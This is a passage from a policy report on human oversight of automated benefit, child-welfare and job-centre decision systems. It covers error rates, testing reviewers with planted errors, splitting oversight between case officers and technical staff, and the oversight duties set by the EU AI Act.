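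The screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had wrongly used zeros to calculate the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether people hired later would do as well. Because they studied past decisions rather than running an experiment, they couldn't separate the effects of these advantages.

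In this study, an error is a score that differed from the one the model should have displayed. The study therefore supports oversight as a protection against bad data, as in Fault B. It provides weaker evidence that officials notice when a model works as designed but misjudges a family.

### Poland's job-seeker profiles

Polish job centres are a much less encouraging example. From 2014 a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using eight facts from their registration and their answers to 16 questions in an interview with a counsellor. The profile determined what help they could apply for, and people in the third profile, about 30% of the unemployed, got very little. Counsellors could change the result but had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

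Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes.

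The override rate also leaves out much of what counsellors did. They filled in the answers, so they could influence the profile before the program calculated it. One question asked what made it hard to find work, and its 22 possible answers didn't include homelessness. For a homeless person, some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The unemployed person couldn't see which answer the counsellor had ticked or appeal against the profile.

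Poland's state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the system used, and the government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

Both systems made it harder to disagree than to agree, yet Allegheny's screeners closed about a third of the cases that the tool labelled as mandatory investigations. This may be partly because the county could investigate only about 45% of referrals, so screeners had to close many files. The screeners also had better information than the Polish counsellors, who had five minutes and knew little about the person beyond the answers that had produced the profile.

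### Corrections that make results worse

Officials who catch many errors can still make the results worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that people sometimes introduce mistakes into accurate or fair outputs, and that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone.

Suppose that officials at the benefits office check all 100,000 of a year's decisions before they take effect, and that the system gets 5% of them wrong. The officials correct 40% of the errors, but they also wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions:

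- The system makes 5,000 wrong decisions. The officials correct 2,000 and leave 3,000.
- It makes 95,000 correct decisions. The officials spoil 2,850 of them.
- The office sends out 5,850 wrong decisions, so the final error rate is 5.85%.

If a system's error rate is *e*, and officials correct a share *c* of its errors but spoil a share *f* of its correct outputs, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Officials reduce errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In this example, they would have to spoil fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs. The more accurate the system is, the more easily officials can increase errors overall. If its error rate were only 1%, they would have to spoil fewer than about 0.4% of the correct outputs to reduce errors.

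The office may still be right to keep the reviews, because some errors matter more than others. If officials correct 2,000 refusals that would have left people without food, but overpay 2,850 people by a few euros, most people would accept the higher error rate.

### Override rates and planted errors

Officials in this example override 4,850 decisions, or 4.85%, which is close to the system's error rate of 5%. A regulator who compared the two figures would probably think the reviews were working well.

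A low override rate is just as ambiguous. All three of these imaginary offices override 1% of 100,000 decisions:

| | System's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful officials | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate system, careless officials | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Officials who override at random | 5,000 | 50 | 950 | 5,900 |

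Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. An authority might respond by setting officers a quota of overrides, which would encourage them to override decisions at random.

The office needs to know how many overrides were right and how many errors the officials missed. To check the overrides, experienced officers can decide a random sample of those cases again. If more than half of the overrides are right, the officials are reducing the number of errors. In the worked example, only 41% would be right.

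The office can estimate how many errors its officers miss by planting errors in their work. The responsible manager selects 100 closed claims for which a lawyer has worked out the correct result from the statute. Technical staff then attach a wrong proposal to each claim at the manager's request. The claims enter the officers' normal queue over several months, and the software stops any decision on them from taking effect. Officers know that some claims are tests but not which ones. If they correct 40 of the 100, the office can be fairly confident that they catch between 30% and 50% of errors of that kind.

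The result applies only to the kinds of error planted in the test. An obviously impossible income is easier to spot than a plausible income that belongs to someone else, so the test should include both. Officers might also catch more errors than usual if planted errors are frequent enough to make them suspicious of every file, but that is unlikely at 100 in 100,000.

The office can use the results to help officers as well as to judge them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Without such data, a case officer who wrongly clears a claim may never learn of the mistake.

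How fast officials work is easier to measure. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits of officials' responses, which could reveal that they approve recommendations too quickly to have checked them. An officer who approves a claim in 20 seconds hasn't compared three months of payslips. A long review is weaker evidence that the officer checked the claim, because one who takes 20 minutes may have left the file open during a phone call.

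### Training, explanations, workload and second reviewers

Warning officials about automation bias has a limited effect. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Practice at deciding without the software may be more useful, since Allegheny's screeners had that experience. An office could hide the score from new officers for their first months on claims, then for a few weeks every year so that they keep the skill. This would cost little, but no one has measured how much it would help in Allegheny or at a benefits office.

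In some of the experiments that Green reviews, explaining a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. The grades on the screen didn't stop professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from following the discriminatory model. But explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, a reference to a particular payslip makes the answer easier to check than a fluent paragraph about why the claimant seems to be a high risk would.

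*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Requiring officers to decide first is the most promising change to how they work, though it takes longer because they have to do the whole task themselves.

People skip checks more often under mental strain, but the evidence doesn't establish a workload limit. Poland's counsellors were short of time, but they had other reasons not to change profiles, so nobody can tell how many more errors they would have caught with 15 minutes instead of five. An office can test the effect of workload by planting the same kinds of error in two teams' queues and giving one team fewer claims.

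Adding a second reviewer can raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether either official can change a decision alone or both must agree. Suppose that two officials independently check every claim in the worked example, and each catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct decisions. If either can change a decision, they will catch 64% of the errors but spoil almost 6% of the correct decisions, and the final error rate will rise to about 7.4%. If both must agree, they will catch only 16% of the errors but spoil almost none of the correct decisions, and the rate will fall to about 4.3%, which is lower than the system's own 5%.

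The second official would then need to see only the 4,850 claims that the first one wants to change. But two colleagues using the same manual and file are unlikely to judge independently, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Requiring a colleague's approval also makes it harder to disagree with the software, which may discourage officials from trying. The office could reduce that effect by also sending the second official a random selection of accepted decisions, without telling her what the first one decided.

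Authorities can also choose more carefully which cases officials see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, people are more accurate when they choose from such a set. With this method, officials spend their time on cases where the software's answer is uncertain. It would not help the claimant in Fault B, because the software treated the wrong woman's earnings as certain.

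### Testing whether oversight works

Laws increasingly require human oversight to be effective, so someone has to test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct its errors.

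Checklists are cheap, but an office could pass every item and still catch no errors. Poland's system would have passed an item on whether staff could change the result. Experiments measure whether officials catch errors, but they require specialists, and the results may not apply to another office or to the next version of the software. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. A clear checklist result can also be misleading, so it would be safer to run experiments in some randomly chosen offices as well.

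Some requirements, such as fairness, are hard to test by any method. The tester has to know the right answer to score an overseer, and people disagree about what counts as fair. Langer and colleagues point out that definitions of fairness conflict and that no system can satisfy all of them. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an authority could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

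This is less of an obstacle for the benefits office's entitlement decisions, because a lawyer can usually work out the correct payment from the statute. For fraud flags, the right answer is often unknown until someone investigates, and for Fault D, the harsh but lawful refusal, there may be no agreed answer. If an authority can't test its overseers on such decisions, it has no basis for telling the public that the overseers' reviews make the system safe.

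## Technical staff as overseers, and ways to divide the work

Case officers see one claim at a time and miss many of the errors in front of them. An authority might therefore prefer to leave oversight to its technical staff, who can read the code and search every claim at once. The argument for this is that technical staff now make many of the choices that case officers used to make, that the most damaging faults lie in a system's design, and that only specialists can find out what caused them.

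### How discretion moved to the people who design systems

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the wide discretion that officials once had in awarding Dutch student grants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

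The ministry began using computers in the mid-1960s. Each time it automated a step, it had to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials in practice just pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new statute in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, so an official assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, applicants began to enter their own data, and the remaining staff turned to developing and maintaining the system or helping the public use it. Bovens and Zouridis call this last stage a system-level bureaucracy. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) extended the label to organisations that use data science to plan their interventions.

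Somebody still had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and which databases to connect. For example, the student grant system's designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, but an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

This history is a good reason to oversee the design of a system, but a weak one for making its designers the overseers, because people with power over decisions normally need someone else to check them. Bovens and Zouridis ask who checks the developers, and suggest that parliament review how an agency translates new rules into software, that the audit office or a separate authority supervise such systems, and that agencies publish their decision trees online. They also count legal policy staff among the new holders of discretion, alongside system designers and IT experts, so the power did not pass to technical staff alone.

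### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

Evidence from Colorado strongly supports the premise that the worst faults lie in design. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron counted more than 900 incorrect rules that programmers built into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised them.

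Colorado is also evidence against leaving oversight to technical staff. A private company, EDS, built the software that ran the rules, but programmers employed by the state wrote the rules, and consultants attributed the errors partly to the programmers' misreading of policy. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), such errors in American benefits systems came more often from mistakes or inattention than from bad intent. Good intentions and access to the code were therefore not enough to prevent them.

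People noticed some of the faults quickly. Newspapers reported the problem affecting cancer patients in 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. In the meantime, eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get correct results from the system, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. An authority that improves only its ability to find faults may also end up with staff who know what is wrong but can't get it fixed.

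The premise about specialists is true of faults in the software. If officers at the benefits office find three wrongly refused claims from people with irregular wages, they can suspect the income rule, but a developer has to find the line of code, check when it was last changed and list the other claims it affected. Robodebt's central fault, however, was in the instructions the programmers received, and a lawyer could identify it without technical help.

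### Encoding a statute means interpreting it

Suppose a developer corrects Fault A, the misstated earnings rule, so that the software averages earnings over three months. A claimant is paid 900 every four weeks, which averages 975 a month over a year, below the income limit of 1,000. Most three-month periods contain three of her paydays, so her average is 900. But one month a year contains two paydays, and any three-month period that includes it has an average of 1,200. The software will refuse her claim in three months out of twelve if it counts wages by payday, but will always grant it if it spreads each payment over the weeks she worked.

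The statute specifies only "three months". Whoever picks one of these methods therefore decides what the law means for everyone paid every four weeks, and a developer may do this without realizing it.

Citron describes a more complicated example, a US law that limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. She warns that programmers may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. She also argues that programmers lack the policy expertise and the properly delegated authority to make such changes, which the public can't see or debate.

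A threshold is a policy choice too. Suppose that, in the year when the fraud model flagged 4,400 honest claims and 600 fraudulent ones, a higher threshold would have flagged 2,500 claims, 450 of them fraudulent. The change would have spared 2,350 honest people a delay and let 150 more frauds through, or about one fraud for every 16 people spared. A data scientist can calculate that ratio but can't determine from statistics whether it is acceptable. The responsible manager has to decide that, because she answers for the programme.

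Technical staff can also influence the law before anyone encodes it. Citron reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Cost is a legitimate consideration, but officials need to know when they are giving up a fairer rule because it is hard to program.

None of this shows that administrators interpret the law better. Citron points out that front-line officials develop their own informal policies, which software may then automate. An office therefore needs a lawyer to approve each interpretation and a developer to explain what the code will do in awkward cases the lawyer might not think of alone, such as a month with two paydays.

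### Developers who check their own work

A developer who tests her own code is likely to repeat any misreading of the statute she made when writing it. She also has reasons not to look too hard for faults, since a serious one may delay the launch or embarrass her team. An authority can reduce both problems by having other technical staff run the tests and a lawyer supply the expected answers.

This is harder when a contractor builds and runs the system. In Colorado, EDS did not test the software for mistakes in the policy it contained, and a 2005 auditor's report found that the company had not assessed the risks to legal compliance. According to Citron, 38 US states had hired contractors to build and oversee their Medicaid systems by 2007, and 20 of those had chosen EDS.

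A supplier shared by many states can correct a fault for all of them at once, but it can also repeat one, so each state needs someone who can tell whether the supplier's explanation is right. Ho, Martin and colleagues write in *Evaluation as Due Process* that American agencies have lacked adequate technical resources for decades. They mention a state agency that said its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". That claim should be checked by comparing the system's decisions with the statute, but an agency without its own technical staff may have to ask the supplier to do it.

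The authority can outsource much of the technical work, but it should employ at least a few people who can run tests, read logs and question the contractor. It should also make sure that its own staff can switch the system off, so that a manager can stop wrongful refusals without first negotiating a change to the contract.

### Overseers before and after the decision

If neither group can do the whole job, the authority has to divide it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes overseers by when they can affect a decision. First-degree overseers, such as a case officer who decides a flagged claim, can change the initial decision. Second-degree overseers, such as an auditor or an official who hears appeals, can only correct it afterwards.

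The data scientist who sets the fraud threshold is hard to classify. She never sees a claim, but her choice determines which claimants the office pays immediately. Laux accepts that developers usually have this kind of influence and would decide case by case whether to give them oversight duties. He notes that in a fully automated system, their judgments may be almost the only human contribution to a decision. Whether or not the office calls her an overseer, she shouldn't also audit the threshold.

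Laux thinks both kinds of overseer can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. They need different skills. Someone who audits a hospital's AI system, for example, may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. Auditors who want repeat business may be lenient with a client, so Laux suggests rotating them, although he concedes that new auditors will know less about the system.

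He also recommends collective decisions, and argues that two people are almost always too few to improve accuracy by pooling their judgments. The earlier example gives this some support. Two officials who must agree lowered the error rate from 5% to about 4.3%, while three who vote by majority would lower it to about 3.5%, if they judge independently. Three reviewers for every claim would be very expensive, but an office could afford them for decisions such as ending someone's only income.

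### Real-time, systemic and compliance overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers check individual outputs and can change them before they cause harm. Systemic overseers, often developers, study results in aggregate and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations. Overseers in each layer can pass a problem to another layer, and one person may have a role in more than one.

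At the benefits office, case officers would be the real-time overseers, data scientists and analysts would be the systemic overseers, and a lawyer or data protection officer would be the compliance overseer. This division is more useful than separating administrators from technical staff because it is based on what each person can observe and change.

The researchers worked through an example in which software scores recorded job interviews. The software may underrate applicants whose first language isn't English, because poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate. A hiring manager checks each applicant's sound quality and transcription errors and can ignore a score. A technician monitors scores by group, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is unfair. Either the technician or the compliance officer can stop the software, but the hiring manager can't. The example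 includes no rule for cases where the technician wants to stop it and the compliance officer doesn't.

In the air traffic control example, by contrast, front-line controllers and supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system themselves. That makes sense because aircraft in flight can't wait for someone to find a manager. Engineers in the example also turn controllers' complaints into technical specifications. A benefits office could use someone in that role, since a developer can't work out what to change from a complaint like "the system gets seasonal workers wrong."

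The framework came out of a research seminar, and the researchers filled in the examples themselves. It is a sensible way to plan oversight, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

### How German agencies divide oversight

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They found that agencies often separate technical oversight from oversight of the subject matter.

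Specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility were often separate from the departments that ran the projects, and could veto those projects. Departments consulted these units in response to specific events, such as a new project or a new type of data. Agencies did not generally treat oversight as a continuing task after approval. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

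Several officials described the relationship between project teams and compliance specialists as adversarial, and some said teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to the specialists. A smaller project may be safer, but a team that expects conflict may also be slow to mention problems. Officials who had worked in mixed groups, such as steering teams that included the specialists, reported more successful projects.

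Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. All the officials had taken a course on AI that the study's first author coordinated, so they may have been more interested in the technology than their colleagues were. Their accounts are still plausible, and they help explain how a system can go unwatched after launch even when the agency has several capable overseers.

### Advice on AI agents

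Schmitz and colleagues expect AI agents to make these problems worse. An agent acts too often for a department to consult a separate unit every time, and it may use databases that belong to several departments. They conclude that departments that use agents must do more of the daily oversight themselves, with central coordination and some central checks.

They give three pieces of advice to people who design oversight tools:

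- Separate the tools so that technical teams and subject experts can each do their own part. The software for monitoring agents often mixes the two.
- Design the screens together with the officials who will use them, in the language of their work. "Emailed an employer before the claimant replied" would mean more to a case officer than an error code.
- Allow for old systems and paper files, which leave gaps in what the software can record, and send a case to a person when automated monitoring isn't sufficient.

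This advice would help at the benefits office, where a case officer can tell that an email to an employer was improper and a developer can find out why the agent sent it. But it gives more work to front-line staff, who often have heavy workloads and few digital skills, according to the interviews. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also influence the judgment of the officials who oversee them. If an office moves oversight to its case officers without giving them fewer claims to handle, oversight will probably get worse.

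### What the office has to settle in advance

In May 2026 the EDPS published a checklist that EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. It covers most of what an office needs to decide before it divides the work, though it does not test legal compliance.

The office should first write down each person's role and how problems move from one person to the next, because overseers often don't know what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists spent 20 minutes checking an AI system's grades for 82 answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the four needs that emerged was a clear understanding of their role and tasks.

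The office also needs a rule for disagreements. The EDPS recommends a documented procedure for breaking ties, with senior management as the last resort, both between overseers and between a person and a system that reports high confidence in its answer. Applying it to the second kind of disagreement is risky, because a case officer who must go through a formal procedure whenever she contradicts such a system may stop doing so. It would be better to let her decision stand and review a sample of these cases afterwards.

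How a dispute is settled should depend on its subject. If a lawyer and a developer disagree about what the statute means, the lawyer's view should prevail. If they disagree about what the code does, they should run a test. The manager should settle disputes about acceptable risk.

The EDPS wants operators to be able to halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Halting the system at the benefits office would delay about 400 claims every working day, including many from people who urgently need the money, so few case officers would dare to do it. The office could instead give them a switch that holds back only refusals (about 48 a day), or one that turns off the fraud flags (about 20 a day) and lets payments continue. Any case officer or data scientist could use either switch for two days, after which the manager would have to confirm or end the halt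 in writing.

After a software update, the office should reconsider the oversight as well as the software. Suppose data scientists retrain the fraud model, and the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent rises from 12% to 30%. Officers who still expect only 12% to be fraudulent will clear too many claims.

When something goes wrong, the EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. This matters for the division of work because people who expect blame will be less willing to report a fault they helped create.

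### The four faults from discovery to repair

| Fault | Who notices | Who diagnoses | Who decides on the repair | Who can stop the harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misstated earnings rule | Officers who decide a random sample again | A lawyer and a developer | The responsible manager | Any officer, by holding back refusals for two days; then the manager |
| B: another woman's earnings | The claimant | A case officer for her claim, a developer for the matching rule | The case officer for her claim, the manager for the rule | The case officer |
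| C: more false flags for people born abroad | An analyst who compares groups | A data scientist | The manager, with legal advice | A data scientist, by turning off the flags for two days; then the manager |
| D: harsh but lawful refusal | The case officer or the claimant | A lawyer | The legislature | Nobody at the office, unless the law allows exceptions |

For Fault A, the lawyer confirms what the statute requires and the developer finds the line that departs from it. The repair may take weeks, so the manager has case officers calculate the claims of people with irregular earnings by hand. If there are 10,000 such claims a year, or 40 per working day, and each takes ten minutes, one additional officer could do them in just under seven hours a day. After the developer has changed the rule and a colleague has tested it, the office still has to deal with past claims. If the fault changed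 2,000 results a year for three years, 6,000 people got the wrong amount. The developer can list them if the system kept their monthly earnings. The manager and the lawyer then have to work out how to pay those who received too little, and whether the law allows or requires the office to recover money from those who received too much.

Fault B is the easiest to correct for one claimant while leaving it in place for everyone else. The case officer sees from the claimant's payslips that the earnings belong to someone else, corrects the claim and moves on to the next file. Unless the officer also reports the error, no developer will learn that the system matches people by name and date of birth alone. Once told, a developer can search for other claimants who share a name and date of birth with another person. The manager can send those claims to a case officer until the software uses another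 identifier, and should consult the data protection officer before collecting one.

With Fault C, the data scientist may find that postcodes are acting as a proxy for country of birth. In the year used in the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 10% of the 18,000 honest claimants born abroad and 2% of the 80,000 born in the country, or 3,400 people in total. Suppose that without postcodes it would have wrongly flagged 4% of those born abroad and 3% of those born in the country, and caught a tenth less fraud. Then 1,080 fewer honest people born abroad and 800 more born in the country would have faced a check. The data scientist can describe this choice precisely, but it involves discrimination law and the office's tolerance for fraud, so she shouldn't make it alone.

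Technical staff have little to diagnose in Fault D. The case officer can report that the sick brother's pension caused the refusal, and a lawyer can look for a power to make an exception. If there is none, the manager can only report the problem to the ministry, preferably with a count of similar refusals. Bovens and Zouridis describe a similar loss of flexibility in Dutch traffic fines. Before 1990, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the law behind the automated system no longer allowed this. They recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when its result is clearly unjust, and panels of citizens who point out circumstances that the software ignores. Either would help the woman only if it existed before her claim arrived.

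### Does dividing the work let everyone avoid it?

When so many people are involved, each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally designated overseers when they filled in their template for the hiring example. In Colorado, where state programmers, a contractor and county caseworkers were all involved, the *Denver Post* headlined one report "Blame Aplenty in Benefits Mess".

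Extra overseers can even reduce the number of errors the office catches. If one official working alone would catch 40% of errors, but two would each catch only 20% because they rely on each other, the two together would catch only 36%.

Giving the whole job to one person would avoid this, but hardly anyone can interpret the statute, test the model and assess payslips equally well. A sole overseer who lacked the necessary skills or powers would mostly be there to take the blame, much as the Detroit detectives did after the mistaken facial recognition match.

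The office can divide the tasks and still make one person responsible for each fault. Whoever discovers a fault reports it to the responsible manager, who names one person to see the repair through and sets a deadline. That person remains responsible until someone else accepts the job in writing. Finnish law similarly relies on named roles. The manager should also publish how long repairs take, because departments would find it hard to blame each other for a published figure like Colorado's two years.

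This arrangement depends heavily on the manager, who may have caused the fault herself by approving an unlawful rule or a threshold that was too low. She would then be deciding whether to investigate her own decision. Staff therefore need a way to report such faults to a person or body outside her chain of command that can suspend the system without her agreement, as Spain's comptroller general can for automated financial procedures.

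## Who has oversight duties under the EU AI Act and border law

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) limits how an office in the European Union can divide its oversight. It gives some duties to the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses the system. Public authorities are usually deployers, but an authority that commissions a model and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider. The benefits office, whose contractor built the fraud model to order, would probably have both sets of duties.

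### Which government systems are high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that matter most to public authorities, including school admissions, recruitment, visa and asylum applications, and legal research for judges. Point 5(a) covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

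The fraud model is less clearly high-risk than a model that decides entitlement, because it only picks claims for a check. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only perform a preparatory or narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people, and a fraud score is a form of profiling. The provider could still argue that picking claims for a check is not evaluating eligibility, but that would be a weak argument at this office, where a high score also stops the payment. The language model that summarises letters is more likely to qualify for the exemption. Its provider would have to document the reasons and, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, would still have to register the system, though with fewer details than before.

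The Act probably doesn't cover the software that calculates entitlements, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A system that didn't learn from data can still count as AI, since Article 10 has a provision for high-risk systems developed without training a model, and elaborate expert systems may qualify. But dividing an annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, almost certainly doesn't. The Act's oversight duties would therefore not have applied to Robodebt, most of Colorado's 900 wrong rules, or Fault A, the misstated earnings rule.

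Tax is another large gap because Annex III doesn't mention tax assessment and, under recital 59, systems that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems. A model that selects tax returns for audit can affect as many people as a benefits model and still create no duties under Articles 14 and 26.

### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 because standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were late.

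The Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, this grace period applies to the type of system, not to each copy. If a supplier sells a fraud model to one city in 2027, a second city could start using the same model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 until August 2030. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to both cities throughout.

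### What the provider builds and the deployer organises

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a screen showing which facts raised a fraud score, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as checking payslips before refusing a flagged claim.

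Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An office would have to keep them much longer to compare a year's false alarms by group, or to trace the claims affected by a fault that lasted three years.

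The Act doesn't specify whether the overseers should be administrators or technical staff. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources, so an office could appoint case officers, data scientists or both.

The 2026 amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26, but they weakened the more general training duty in Article 4. That article used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A case officer who oversees a high-risk system will still need the competence that Article 26 requires, but a colleague who uses an ordinary chatbot may get much less training.

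Another amendment helps with Fault C, the higher rate of false alarms for people born abroad. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. They must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. This gives the office's analysts a legal basis for a check that privacy rules might otherwise have prevented. The article creates no obligation to look for bias.

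Under Article 27, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Private bodies that provide public services have the same duty, as do companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, who it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

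Since the amendments, a deployer can save work by reusing parts of its data protection impact assessment. Article 27 requires a description of the oversight, not evidence that it works, so the benefits office could complete the form without knowing what share of wrong flags its officers catch.

The threat of a fine may not make a public authority investigate, because each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined under the EU AI Act.

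### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The provider has to supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability | What it concerns | Who could have it at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The system's working and patterns in its outputs | A data scientist and an analyst |
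| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | The overseer's own judgment | Case officers |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Outputs, with some knowledge of how the system produces them | Case officers, with an explanation from a data scientist |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Mostly single outputs | Case officers for one claim, the responsible manager for a whole group of claims |
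| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | The system's working, usually because of something seen in its outputs | Any officer or data scientist for two days, then the manager |

The list emphasizes outputs. An overseer needs to understand what the system can and can't do, but Article 14(4) doesn't require her to examine its code, weights or training data.

The Act leaves that examination largely to the provider, who must check the quality of the data, test the system's accuracy and write the technical documentation. For most systems in Annex III, the provider also assesses its own compliance. According to the European Parliament and Council, biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list whose assessment may involve an outside body. If the fraud model's provider never compared error rates by country of birth, no outside body has to do so before launch, and the office's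 overseers would have to notice any difference in the outputs.

Article 14(4) is also little help with Fault D, the harsh but lawful refusal. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three ways human oversight is supposed to make decisions fairer. People may correct errors and bias, they can be held accountable when software can't, and they can show empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability or is caring for siblings. *Better together?* concludes that the Act supports these aims only partially. Ability (d) lets a case officer discard a fraud score, but it doesn't let her depart from the statute that counts the dying brother's pension.

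### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A rule that two officials must agree works best if they judge independently, so the word "separately" is essential here. If each officer would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, two officers judging independently will both confirm only 9%. However, they will also both confirm only 81% of correct matches if each recognises 90%.

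The AI Act's requirement that two people verify a remote biometric identification doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers most of the public authorities likely to use such systems. Recital 73 also makes the requirement easier to meet, because one of the two people may be the system's operator.

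The AI Act's definition of identification covers comparison with any reference database, including a short watchlist. It excludes verification, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with her own photo. The guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), draws a different line. It distinguishes identification, which searches a complete database, from recognition, which searches a limited group chosen beforehand, and says that the Act is concerned with identification. This could lead a police force to conclude wrongly that a short watchlist is outside the rule.

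### What people oversee, when, and who they are

In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (2023), the legal scholar Lena Enqvist asked what has to be overseen, when and by whom under the Commission's original proposal. She found the proposal incomplete and unclear in places, and criticised it for relying too much on providers to secure the infrastructure for oversight. Legislators later changed the text, so her three questions are worth asking again of the final Act.

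Article 14(4) of the AI Act is now fairly concrete about what to oversee, though a provider can cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that a simple system needs less oversight.

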